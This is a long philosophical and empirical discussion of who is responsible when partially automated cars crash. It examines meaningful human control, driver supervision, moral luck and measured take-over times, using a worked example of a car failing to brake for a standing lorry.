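Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that a dual-mode vehicle scored 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement, and 2 each for understanding and moral awareness, so its final score was 2 out of 5. They present the table as a compressed version that engineers and policymakers can refine, and the scores in it are subjective judgements.

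The standing lorry shows how the procedure works, and also a flaw in it. Suppose an evaluator considers the automated system, the driver and the manufacturer's design team, and gives these invented but plausible scores:

| Aspect | Automated system | Driver | Design team | Highest score | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, operational control | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B, human involvement | not scored | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
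| C, understanding and ability | not scored | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D, moral awareness | not scored | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The automated system gets 5 for operational control because it is steering and controlling the speed. The driver could take over but is exerting almost no control. The driver scores well for human involvement because they are sitting at the wheel and have a duty to supervise. The design team decided how the car would respond to obstacles but cannot do anything in the four seconds before impact.

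The scores for understanding and moral awareness are the important ones. The driver can use the pedals but does not know that the car may ignore a standing lorry, and perhaps overestimates their own ability to react. The design team knows about this limitation, but it may consider the question of responsibility closed because its company's manual makes the driver responsible. The driver knows that drivers have to answer for crashes.

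The final score is 4 out of 5, which is surprisingly high given that the car is about to hit a lorry. The procedure has combined the design team's knowledge with the driver's moral awareness, but tracing requires at least one person to have both. If the evaluator keeps each person's scores together, the driver gets 2, the lower of the driver's scores for C and D. The design team also gets 2, so the final score falls to 2.

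Tracing fails in the lorry case because one party knows about the danger and another accepts the responsibility, much as Calvert and colleagues found in the three crashes. Adding up everyone's good qualities hides this split, so the cascade should follow one person at a time from C to D.

If the driver had practised with the system and learned which obstacles it misses, the driver's score for C might rise to 4, and tracing would be fairly good. Tracing would also improve if the design team came to see itself as answerable for such crashes, even if the driver learned nothing. In either case, the car would still not brake. Good tracing gives people someone to hold responsible, but it prevents a collision only if that person can act on what they know.

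### Operational control without meaningful control

Partial automation can therefore leave operational control in place while meaningful human control is missing. Calvert and colleagues found this in the crashes in Florida, Arizona and California. They attribute operational control in those crashes to the automation rather than to the drivers, who were doing nothing to move the cars, but the controls worked on either description.

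Their conclusion about tracking is based on a single failure to brake in each crash. But a careful driver who fails to notice one lorry in thirty years still has guidance control. Likewise, a single failure cannot show that a car and its driver were unresponsive to reasons. Showing that would require knowing how they would behave in many similar situations.

The details of the crashes partly answer this. The Florida car missed the trailer while working as designed, so it might well have missed similar trailers in similar conditions. This looks like a lasting inability to recognise a reason. Uber's test car in Arizona registered the reason to brake but could not act on it. It detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision and determined 1.3 seconds before it that braking was necessary, but its emergency braking manoeuvres were switched off.

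In both designs, the driver was supposed to make up for what the car could not do. If drivers usually manage this, the car and driver together might still respond to reasons well enough. The theory of meaningful human control provides the criterion, but only evidence about drivers can show whether these designs meet it.

### Wood's thermostat

Wood, who writes mainly about weapons, thinks tracking is the wrong requirement altogether. Suppose he sets his office thermostat to 72°F (about 22°C). A colleague whose medical condition makes cold rooms dangerous is coming to a meeting, which gives Wood a moral reason to turn up the heating. The thermostat cannot respond to this reason, but it is still under his control, and if he forgets about his colleague, the failure is his.

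Wood argues that he would still control even a thermostat that learns how warm he feels and adjusts the heating accordingly. If he wears a thick sweater on the day of the meeting, the thermostat will make the room colder. In his view, he has then simply neglected a duty, just as someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with criminal negligence.

Wood's own test is whether a machine extends its user's will. The user has to know enough about the machine to foresee reasonably well what it will do and to limit where and how it operates, but does not have to watch it. For example, a crew that knows an autonomous anti-tank weapon confuses bulldozers with tanks could send it into an area where they expect no bulldozers. Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading", in which people leave their judgments to a machine. His main example is software that recommends military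 targets. A human approves every strike, but the recommendation has already shaped that person's thinking, and the approval may be mere deference.

The Delft philosophers could answer that the thermostat's owner is part of the system, and that the owner and thermostat together failed to track a relevant reason, the colleague's needs. This answer saves the tracking condition but concedes much of what Wood wants, since the failure lies in what the owner did with the thermostat.

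Ordinary cruise control is much like the thermostat. The driver chooses a speed, the car keeps to it, and a driver who chooses badly can hardly blame the car. A Level 2 system is less like a thermostat because, although the driver decides when to switch it on, the manufacturer has decided which obstacles it will brake for, and the driver may not know which ones. A driver who does not know that the car might not brake for a stationary lorry cannot foresee what it will do, and so has poor control by Wood's standard too. A driver who knows this and stops watching anyway resembles the person firing into the air.

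Wood's objection therefore weakens the Delft verdict on partial automation less than it weakens the Delft theory. Without tracking, the verdict depends on what users understand and can do, which is close to what tracing requires. But Wood's approach is stricter with well-informed drivers, because it does not accept the car's inability to respond to moral reasons as an excuse.

The distinction between extending and offloading also applies better to drivers than to cars. One driver may use a Level 2 system to hold a lane while continuing to judge the traffic ahead. Another may see the car driving steadily and conclude that the road must be clear. The second driver has offloaded judgement to the same system that extends the first driver's will. Similarly, Wood says the effect of decision-support software depends on its design and its users' training. Most car buyers do not receive the kind of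 training that military operators normally do.

### Calvert's principles

Philosophers have worked on the theory for longer than engineers have, and it shows in how little of it a car designer could use directly. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to make it practical. Calvert, a traffic researcher at Delft, reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, along with related ideas such as certification and contestable AI, and derived nine principles:

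- Near and distant influence: distinguish the people close to the machine's operation, such as its user, from designers, regulators and society.
- Tracing: make sure that capable people understand the system and their responsibility for it.
- Tracking: make the system respond to human reasons, and let people challenge its behaviour.
- The whole system: examine the machine together with its users, surroundings and institutions.
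- Design and evaluation: use meaningful human control both to design new systems and to assess existing ones.
- Updating: improve the system through deliberate changes, such as new software or user training, and through what the user and the machine learn from experience.
- Broad involvement: include a wide range of affected and knowledgeable people.
- Joint control: state clearly what the machine does and what the human does.
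- Redundancy: provide safeguards in case something fails.

The accompanying framework maps the influences on a machine. The machine and its user are at the centre, perhaps with a remote supervisor. Around them are the designers, the people who train users, and the machine's surroundings. Governments, regulators and society are further out. Someone applying the framework identifies who belongs in each position, how they can affect the machine, and whether they know enough to do it well.

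Calvert says that redundancy is the one principle missing from the existing theory. Calvert allows the user to serve as a form of redundancy, as the driver already does in Level 2 cars by acting as the car's backup. But the basic arrangement includes no backup for the driver. A manufacturer could nominally satisfy the redundancy principle by pointing to the driver, unless it also had to show that the driver could do the job. Calvert's framework could catch this because it calls for an assessment of each agent's knowledge and ability, but it doesn't specify what level is sufficient.

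Tracking remains the hardest part to put into practice. Calvert says designers must define and validate the relevant reasons separately for each system. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, adds that this requires ways to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons. He also regards meaningful human control as a principle to guide design, not a state that a car finally reaches.

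Attempts to quantify reasons have been narrow so far. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a mathematical model of a highly automated car that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist, balancing safety against arriving on time. The modellers included only the variables needed for this situation, and many of the links between them rested on assumptions. Changes in a society's values and in how much danger it will accept were too difficult to model. After a crash, people may argue about parts of the theory that are harder to calculate.

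The principle of updating also has a weakness. Calvert expects users to become better at controlling a system as they gain experience with it, which is plausible if the system often makes small, visible mistakes. But a driver whose car has stopped for every vehicle in two years of commuting has no experience of it failing to stop, and may by now be less inclined to watch for that failure.

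## The case for holding the supervising user responsible

The driver approaching the standing lorry chose to switch the system on when they could have driven manually, and the system's instructions told them to be ready to brake at all times. They also exposed other people to the risk, including whoever was in the lorry. Tesla took roughly this position after the 2016 crash in Florida. Nyholm (2017) reports in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that the company described its customer as "always in control and responsible", though it also promised to improve its sensors.

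Limited control does not necessarily excuse the driver. Nyholm imagines equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. Its user knows that it is dangerous and that they cannot predict or control it. Someone who uses it anyway is responsible for the harm it does. By this reasoning, a driver who knows they have little control over a Level 2 car has a good reason not to switch the system on.

Supervision may also save lives. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, suppose that automated cars reduce accidents by 15% and that watchful users would lower the death rate by another 15%. Users would then seem to have a moral obligation to watch. The example concerns cars that can drive themselves, so the obligation should be at least as strong for Level 2 cars, which depend on a supervisor. But Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin limit the obligation to dangers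 the user could reasonably anticipate in time to react.

Both sides can therefore accept the principle of fair opportunity. They disagree about when the driver had the opportunity.

### The argument from earlier fault

A driver who looks up from a phone two seconds before impact can no longer stop in time. But they could have left the phone alone, and may be to blame for not doing so, just as a drunk driver is to blame for drinking before driving.

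In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian while driving home. His reflexes are too impaired for him to avoid the collision. He is still responsible, because he controlled whether he got drunk and should have known what might follow. Philosophers call this kind of argument "tracing", but it is separate from the tracing condition of meaningful human control.

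The argument requires both earlier control and reasonable foresight. In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) objects that foresight often seems to be missing. One of his examples is Jeff, who at 15 turns himself into a jerk to attract girls. As a middle-aged manager, Jeff lays off employees with great insensitivity, which he could not have foreseen as a teenager. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that he only needed to foresee that he would treat some people badly. Similarly, a driver only needs to foresee that the car might meet something it cannot handle while nobody is watching, not that it will meet a lorry on a particular stretch of motorway.

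Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, points out that people can be responsible for a loss of control either by causing it or by going ahead when they know they will lack control. The drunk driver does both, first by drinking and then by getting into the car. A driver who picks up a phone causes the loss of control, while one who switches the system on knowing that their attention usually wanders goes ahead despite knowing they will lack control. But Porter applies the same reasoning to the people who design and approve autonomous systems, because they decide how much the machine will do without human control. The argument from earlier fault can therefore apply to the manufacturer as well as the driver.

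### When the system produces the lapse

The comparison with drunk driving works well for the driver with the phone, but less well for one who puts the phone away, means to watch, and loses focus after half an hour in which nothing happens. If supervising a car tends to make people lose focus, the lapse comes partly from using the product as the manufacturer intended.

Alcohol also impairs people predictably, which is one reason to blame those who drink before driving, but it isn't sold as a driving aid. A closer comparison would be a medicine that a company sells as a driving aid, with a leaflet telling drivers to stay alert, even though it makes many of them drowsy. The first time a driver nodded off after taking it, most of the blame would seem to belong to the company. A driver who had already nodded off twice would deserve blame for taking it again.

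Canadian law has had a similar difficulty with intoxication. *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication* (Tiffany, 2025) discusses a rule that let courts substitute a defendant's intention to become intoxicated for the intention to commit an offence, regardless of what the defendant could have foreseen. Tiffany mentions a man who smoked marijuana to relax and fall asleep, but entered a state close to automatism and assaulted his roommate. It seems unfair to infer an intention to assault someone from an intention to relax. The Supreme Court of Canada struck the rule down in May 2022, and Parliament replaced it with one that requires that the danger was objectively foreseeable.

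A similar requirement for Level 2 drivers would make blame depend on what they could foresee about their own attention. Most people know that alcohol impairs driving, but probably far fewer know how supervising a machine affects their attention. Drivers who have repeatedly noticed their attention drifting have had a warning, so the argument from earlier fault is stronger against them than against someone on their first long journey.

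Tiffany rejects even the revised Canadian rule, because a person should be at fault at the time they commit the wrong. On this view, the drunk person's wrong is becoming dangerously intoxicated, and what they do afterwards is a harmful consequence. Likewise, the inattentive driver's wrong would be to stop watching, and the crash would be a consequence. This describes the driver more accurately, since they may have done everything they could in the last two seconds.

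### Responsibility gaps and control gaps

If an earlier fault can usually be found somewhere, there may be no responsibility gaps at all. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) defend this conclusion in *Artificial agents*. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But people can only have a reason to do what is possible, so it must be possible to blame someone. The definition therefore contradicts itself.

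This argument relies on a demanding sense of "fitting". It does not rule out a more modest kind of gap, in which harm seems to call for blame although nobody deserves it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain such cases in two ways. Sometimes nobody is to blame, as when a careful driver has a collision because the sun was in her eyes. In other cases, someone is indirectly to blame. In their example, the safety officers and managers of an industrial facility fail to put crucial safety measures in place, and a mechanical failure injures a worker. The operators have an excuse, but the officers and managers are to blame.

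In their view, the real fault in such cases is a control gap, which exists when an agent has less control than it morally should have. They measure this by risk, so an agent has one exactly when it poses a morally unacceptable risk to others. A drunk driver has a control gap before hitting anybody, and a machine could have one for years without an accident. The acceptable risk may also be lower for machines than for people, so a car that crashes less often than human drivers might still have a control gap.

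This undercuts the version of the illusion argument in which crashes of partly automated cars create blame that belongs to nobody, and users receive it because they are closest. If Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right, no such blame exists. Either the crash was an accident for which nobody should be blamed, or somebody is at fault and we should find out who.

Their view supports another version, in which the manufacturer sold a car whose safety depended on supervision that most people cannot provide. Such a car would have a control gap, and the people who design, build and regulate the car would have a duty to close that gap. A user who could not supervise the car would have an excuse. This version assumes only that responsibility can be misdirected, so it does not matter whether responsibility can disappear.

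Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue for excusing operators in organisations, where bad management can create obstacles that staff cannot remove. Drivers usually have more choice about using the system, and they can create their own control gap by picking up a phone. In that case, both driver and manufacturer may be to blame.

### The user as supervisor in a collaboration

Nyholm also holds the user responsible, but with a different argument, based on the relationship between driver and car. An automated car pursues goals and follows rules, but people set those goals and supervise how it pursues them. Nyholm therefore regards driving as a collaboration in which the human has authority over the machine. He compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary, so the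 adult is responsible. A driver who supervises a car on autopilot is responsible for the same reason.

Sometimes the main people responsible are the car's makers rather than its driver. In another of Nyholm's cases, the makers monitor how the car performs and update it to match their own judgement of how it should drive. To decide who is responsible, he suggests asking who supervises the car, who can start or stop it, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is better placed to observe it, and who understands how it works, at least in outline. Ownership and people's roles matter too.

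An ordinary Level 2 car fits both cases, because the driver supervises it and can stop it, while the manufacturer largely determines its driving style and understands it better. Nyholm recognises that the traveller may set the goal while the company determines how it is reached, and he leaves the division of responsibility open. When he argues for holding the driver responsible, he also assumes that the driver is supervising and would take over if needed, which contradicts the illusion argument.

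de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that the answers to these questions can point to different people who are not working together. Someone driving to the grocery store and the programmers of the car's navigation software each collaborate with the car, but hardly with one another. Even a complete list of those involved would not show how much blame each deserves, or whether their shares add up to what people think the harm calls for.

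In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher argues that people want to punish someone when an agent causes serious harm, and that robots will cause more and more such harm. Robots cannot deserve punishment, and their makers will often not be culpable enough to deserve it either, so the desire to punish will have no appropriate target. Danaher calls this possible shortfall a retribution gap. A liability gap is easier to close, for example with an insurance fund.

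Danaher sees a retribution gap with highly autonomous robots but not with remotely operated drones, whose controllers can take the blame. A Level 2 car falls somewhere in between, and it already has a driver whom people can punish. Danaher warns that an unsatisfied desire for retribution can lead to scapegoating, and the driver is an obvious target. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the retributive intuitions themselves. If they are unreliable, public anger after a crash is poor evidence that the driver, or anyone else, deserves punishment.

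### Two inattentive drivers

Suppose two drivers in Level 2 cars each look at their phones for ten seconds. One has a clear road ahead, and the other hits a lorry and kills someone. Most people would blame the second driver far more, although both behaved the same. Philosophers call it moral luck when a person's blameworthiness depends partly on factors beyond their control. A partly automated car makes most lapses harmless by keeping its lane and its distance, so whether a particular lapse causes harm depends largely on luck.

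Story (2022), in *Driving with the Machine*, thinks drivers are subject to this kind of luck. He rode in a Tesla running a test version of the company's Full Self-Driving software. Its owner, Charlie, watched closely, took over when the software did something egregious, and called this a team effort. Story argues that people who act together can be to blame for what their partners do, and that something similar applies to drivers using such software. If a crash would not have happened without the driver's negligence, the driver is blameworthy for it, even if the designers are too. A driver who did nothing wrong should still feel a special kind of regret, and perhaps apologise, but this is different from deserving blame.

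Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject moral luck. They discuss an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel in which a child runs into the road and a driver cannot stop. Nagel thinks the driver has nothing to reproach themselves for if they were entirely without fault, but a great deal if they were driving slightly too fast. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object that no driver is entirely without fault, since everyone who drives knowingly takes some risk of killing someone. They argue that it would be absurd for chance to have no moral importance for a perfect driver but enormous importance for one who falls slightly short.

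The objection works against a sharp threshold. But a defender of moral luck could say that bad luck increases blame in proportion to the fault, adding almost nothing for a careful driver and a lot for one who was watching a film. This version seems more plausible, and it fits the common reaction to drunk drivers.

The two drivers with phones are equally to blame for looking away, whichever view of moral luck is right. It is much less certain that the second driver also deserves blame for the death. When users have no duty to supervise their autonomous cars, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would spread the cost of crashes across all users through a tax or compulsory insurance, because all users take a similar risk.

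### Incentives for drivers and manufacturers

Another practical argument for blaming users is that they would watch even less if they knew someone else would take the blame. This is plausible for drivers who choose to use their phones. But blame can influence only what people can control, and it cannot make anyone react faster. Drivers also already have a strong reason to avoid crashes, since they are in the car. The philosophers offer no measurements of how much the prospect of blame adds to this.

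Some of the blame could still be false, even if it added a lot. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call it defamation to say publicly that someone's inattention caused a death if that person never had a real chance to prevent it. They consider this especially serious when the state makes the accusation.

The argument applies to manufacturers too. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin cite Marchant and Lindor's warning that full protection from liability would reduce or remove the incentive to make marginal improvements in safety. Danaher considers making a company's senior managers answerable for its robots, as military commanders are for their troops. This should encourage companies to release robots more cautiously or build in safeguards such as kill switches. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also worry that too much liability could delay cars that would save lives, but they would not protect a company that knowingly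 sold a car with major safety defects because they were too expensive to fix, as they say happened with the Ford Pinto.

Manufacturers can probably do more in response to such pressure than drivers can. A company can develop a better way to detect inattention and install it in all its cars, whereas a driver has to resist distraction on every journey. Incentives are therefore a reason to put pressure on both, rather than to excuse the manufacturer whenever the driver was careless. A fine for using a phone at the wheel would also deter drivers, and it would treat them the same whether or not they were unlucky enough to crash.

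### What a warning and a click can do

The user may also have consented to the arrangement, for example by accepting a screen of instructions before using the system. A buyer can easily find out that a Level 2 car needs supervision, but it is harder for them to know which obstacles the car misses, whether an update has changed this, and how well their attention will hold up after months without an incident. An instruction to watch the road doesn't give the buyer this information. A warning that the car may not brake for stationary vehicles is much more useful, and it strengthens the case against a driver who reads it and then looks away.

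A user's responsibility depends mainly on what they know, so clicking "accept" adds little to it. Someone who taps the button in a car park while their family waits may learn nothing from the text. Not reading it may be a fault of its own, but agreeing to react within one second doesn't make anyone able to do so.

A warning is also evidence against the manufacturer, because it shows that the company expected some drivers to stop watching. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that people who arrange for an artificial agent to do something wrong on their behalf are indirectly to blame because they arranged it. So it seems that a company could not escape blame by adding a disclaimer to a car that it knew people could not supervise. An honest warning would be a stronger defence if the car's design helped drivers to follow it.

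Consent also binds only the people who give it. A well-informed driver might agree to accept responsibility for their own injuries, but the people in the lorry agreed to nothing. The driver's carelessness is worse because it endangered these strangers, and the manufacturer cannot justify itself to them by citing its agreement with the driver. Porter's test, which applies to both the driver and the manufacturer, is whether their purpose in handing the task to a machine justified the risk they imposed on others.

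Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest how such a risk could be justified without consent. If automated cars lower everyone's risk, introducing them is in everyone's interest, including that of the few people they later kill. Seat belts are similar, since they are worth having even though they occasionally do more harm than good. This justification fails if the cars increase the risk to an identifiable group. Suppose Level 2 cars made motorways safer for the people inside them but more dangerous for road workers beside parked vehicles. Neither the lower total number of deaths nor the driver's consent would justify the added risk to the workers.

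## Whether a supervising driver can step in in time

Whether a driver had a fair chance to prevent a crash depends on both the last few seconds before it and the uneventful half hour before that. Physics determines how quickly the driver has to act, and psychologists and traffic engineers have measured how quickly people do act, mostly in simulators but increasingly in drivers' own cars.

### Why supervising is difficult

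The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate as much of a job as they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must handle the hardest moments with little recent practice and spend the remaining time on tiring monitoring. Bainbridge concluded that automation can increase the training operators need.

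Several things can go wrong for a supervising driver:

- Falling vigilance: people get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. One explanation is that attention shrinks when a task demands little, so less of it is available when the demand suddenly rises.
- Loss of situation awareness: this is the grasp of what is nearby, what it means and what will happen next. A driver who looks up may see the lorry at once but need longer to realise that it is standing still and that the car is not braking.
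- Mode confusion: the driver is wrong about what the system is doing. In some cars, a small correction at the wheel leaves the automatic steering on, and in others it switches it off. Most drivers believe that theirs stays on, whether or not it does, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund.) A driver who is wrong about this could nudge the wheel, let go, and leave nobody steering.
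- Fading skill: people who rarely do a task by hand get worse at it. Drivers probably lose less than airline pilots do, since most of them still drive manually on ordinary roads.

For the standing lorry, vigilance and situation awareness matter most, because pressing a brake pedal hard takes little skill.

### Two seconds to brake

At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, the car covers the 110 metres to the lorry in about 4 seconds. If it can brake at 7 m/s², a reasonable figure for an emergency stop on a dry road, its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

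27.8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 55 metres

The car covers the other 55 metres in about 2 seconds. In that time, the driver has to notice the lorry, understand that the car will not stop, move a foot to the pedal and press it. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², stopping takes 77 metres and leaves the driver about 1.2 seconds.

On the dry road, a driver who starts braking fully after 2.5 seconds hits the lorry at about 51 km/h. One who starts half a second later, at 3 seconds, hits it at about 72 km/h. Swerving might avoid the collision if the next lane is free, but the driver has to check that first.

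An attentive driver may see the lorry from several hundred metres away. Someone driving manually would begin to slow down then, but a supervising driver expects the car to do it. A gentle stop at 3 m/s² takes about 129 metres, so the lack of braking becomes a sign of failure only at around that distance. About 2.6 seconds later, even hard braking can no longer stop the car in time. Drivers could avoid this problem by always braking early themselves, but then they would hardly be using the system.

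### Measured take-over times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest comparison of take-over times, combined 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from a warning or critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds overall, 2.14 seconds for Level 2 systems, and 2.25 seconds in urgent situations at any level.

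These averages are slightly longer than the 2 seconds available in the lorry case. But people take more time when they have more time, so an average partly reflects how much of a hurry they were in. Other features of the studies make the averages look too favourable:

- Of the 520 averages, 486 came from conditions in which the system asked the driver to take over. When studies compared the same situation with and without such a request, drivers took about 0.6 seconds longer without it.
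- Drivers who never reacted did not count towards the averages.
- Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. On the road, the first time may be the one that matters.
- The clock stopped when the driver began to act, which can be some time before the car is braking fully.

Drivers holding a phone or another device took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over, compared with 2.54 for those with free hands. Surprisingly, the 34 averages from conditions without a takeover request were shorter overall than the rest, at 2.40 seconds. This is probably because these conditions differed in other ways. For example, more of them involved Level 2 systems, whose drivers were already supposed to be watching the road.

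Nearly all these studies used simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite 1,143 take-overs in real cars from four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, which would be fast enough to stop for the lorry. However, take-over times have a long tail of slow responses, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the risk of a collision depends on that tail rather than the mean.

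### Failures without a warning

The standing lorry is an example of a silent failure, in which the system misses a hazard and gives no alert. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 in a moving simulator, where each driver faced six silent failures. In three of them the hazard was in plain view, such as roadworks or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three it was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. The first sign of danger appeared at least 8 seconds ahead, but drivers failed to take over in about 15% of the events. They did worse at night and with hidden hazards.

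The rate on real roads could be higher or lower. These drivers had practised with a silent failure beforehand and then met six more in one drive, so they had good reason to stay alert. Three-quarters of them also had a display that showed what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both. But people may be less careful in a simulator because nobody gets hurt. Wang and colleagues also counted a take-over as successful as soon as the driver pressed the brake pedal by more than 10% or turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees, and then paused the simulation. The average lead time was about 1.1 seconds, so some of these take-overs might still have ended in a collision.

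*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delft experiment on how drivers' reactions relate to their feeling of control. In a virtual-reality simulator, 24 participants sat in a car that travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane road, overtaking slower vehicles while others came towards it. They could steer but not brake. In every automated trial, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without alerting the driver, and would have hit the motorcyclist if the driver had not intervened. Each participant completed four trials with shared control of the steering and four with traded control, in which the automation gave way once the driver applied enough force.

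Participants reacted faster with shared control and kept a longer time to collision, which is the time left before impact if speeds stay the same. After each trial, they rated whether they had enough control. Slower reactions went with higher ratings, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted.

George and colleagues suggest that people who react late feel more in control because they have to make a larger correction. Another possible explanation is that people who feel in control relax and react late, but shared control came with both higher ratings of control and faster reactions, which counts against this. The researchers treat their results as preliminary because the participants were few and had similar backgrounds. If the finding holds up, a driver's sincere statement that they felt in control would be poor evidence that they could react in time.

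### Take-overs on real roads

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 take-overs by 364 drivers, mostly in North America. The recordings came from cars equipped with openpilot, driver-assistance software that can steer a car or only record what the factory system does. For most of their analysis, they used 6,206 take-overs in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, and left out those that led to a turn, a lane change or a stop at a traffic light.

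When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the median lead was only 0.08 seconds and pressing the brake commonly switches the system off. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off, so the danger often grows briefly after the driver has responded.

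Some recordings also appear to show drivers intervening in time. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle was visible on the video but was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late, or did not match them. The recordings cannot show which component was at fault, but these drivers responded to a vehicle that the car may have missed.

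Most conflicts with moving traffic are easier to resolve than the lorry case. If the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, the braking needed to avoid it is the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs to brake at about 7 m/s² if it is two seconds from hitting a stationary lorry. It needs only 1.25 m/s², which is gentle braking, if it is two seconds from hitting a vehicle moving 18 km/h slower. A driver may therefore handle hundreds of the easier cases without showing that they could handle the lorry case.

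The dataset cannot be used to calculate how often drivers fail to take over, because it contains only cases in which they did. Many of the drivers contributed their own recordings, so they may be more interested in the technology than most car owners.

### What Tesla drivers say they do

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, used interviews to assess the tracking and tracing conditions in everyday driving. They had 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, averaging 78 minutes, and analysed the 99 that were not in German. The interviewers had recruited most participants through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts and had not asked about meaningful human control itself.

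To assess tracking, Suryana and colleagues searched the transcripts for passages about four safety features. For each one, they judged whether the feature had worked as Tesla describes and whether the driver had felt safe with it. More than 80% of the passages about lane-departure avoidance and blind-spot monitoring were positive in both respects. The passages about automatic emergency braking and collision warnings were more mixed. Some drivers said these features had saved them from a crash, while others described sudden braking for no reason or a failure to react to debris on a motorway.

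The researchers assessed tracing using four requirements from Tesla's instructions: keep both hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to correct the car, and accept responsibility for it. Thirty-nine drivers said they kept both hands on the wheel, and 13 said they used one. One driver described resting their hands under the wheel on the motorway and jiggling it whenever a prompt appeared. Nineteen explicitly accepted responsibility, including one who expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot.

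Suryana and colleagues conclude that the two systems do not fully satisfy the conditions of meaningful human control. They are probably right, but their test of tracing mostly measures whether drivers follow Tesla's instructions rather than whether they understand the car. By assessing only the driver, Suryana and colleagues also adopt Tesla's view of who should answer for the car, although someone at Tesla might have met the tracing condition instead.

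Many drivers said they were more alert and more prepared to intervene with Full Self-Driving Beta, which they considered riskier, than with Autopilot on the motorway. One was less prepared with Autopilot because it had made fewer mistakes. Bainbridge's irony applies here because these drivers were less ready to correct Autopilot, the system they trusted more.

Some drivers said they paid more attention when supervising the car than when driving it themselves. They said that because they no longer had to make constant small steering corrections, they looked further ahead, checked their mirrors more often and got less tired. This is plausible on a long journey, although the interviews contain no measurements of where they looked. One of these drivers admitted to sometimes getting distracted. Another had become so used to automatic steering that switching it off felt like learning to drive again.

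### Attention and crashes in the field

Researchers who observed drivers directly found that they paid less attention overall. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two month-long studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, drivers were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do something similar while using Volvo's Pilot Assist than while driving unassisted, according to Colorado DOT's reprint of the release. Some did so more often as they became comfortable with the system.

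The second study followed 14 first-time users of partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot. They covered over 19,300 km with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every 5 km (Malay Mail, 2024). They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. That would be too slow in the case of the lorry, but responses to a reminder may not show how quickly drivers react in an emergency. The nudge is also weak evidence of attention, because the car at the time monitored drivers only by measuring force on the wheel, which they could apply without looking up.

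Drivers' behaviour also depends on the design of the system. An earlier field study, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found that drivers were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel when using only adaptive cruise control than when driving manually, but were more likely to do so when using Pilot Assist, which also steers. In the survey on shared steering, drivers whose cars allow small corrections were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, though what they said may not match what they do.

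IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partly automated cars crash less often, although they might be expected to if supervision worked well. Its president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats, calling it a convenience rather than a safety technology. The main evidence concerns BMW and Nissan cars. *IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes* explains that the institute's researcher Jessica Cicchino examined police reports from 17 American states for 2013 to 2022. Partial automation appeared to help at first, but crash rates were similar on fast roads, where drivers are likely to use it, and on slow roads, where it has little to offer. Something else about the cars may therefore explain the apparent benefit.

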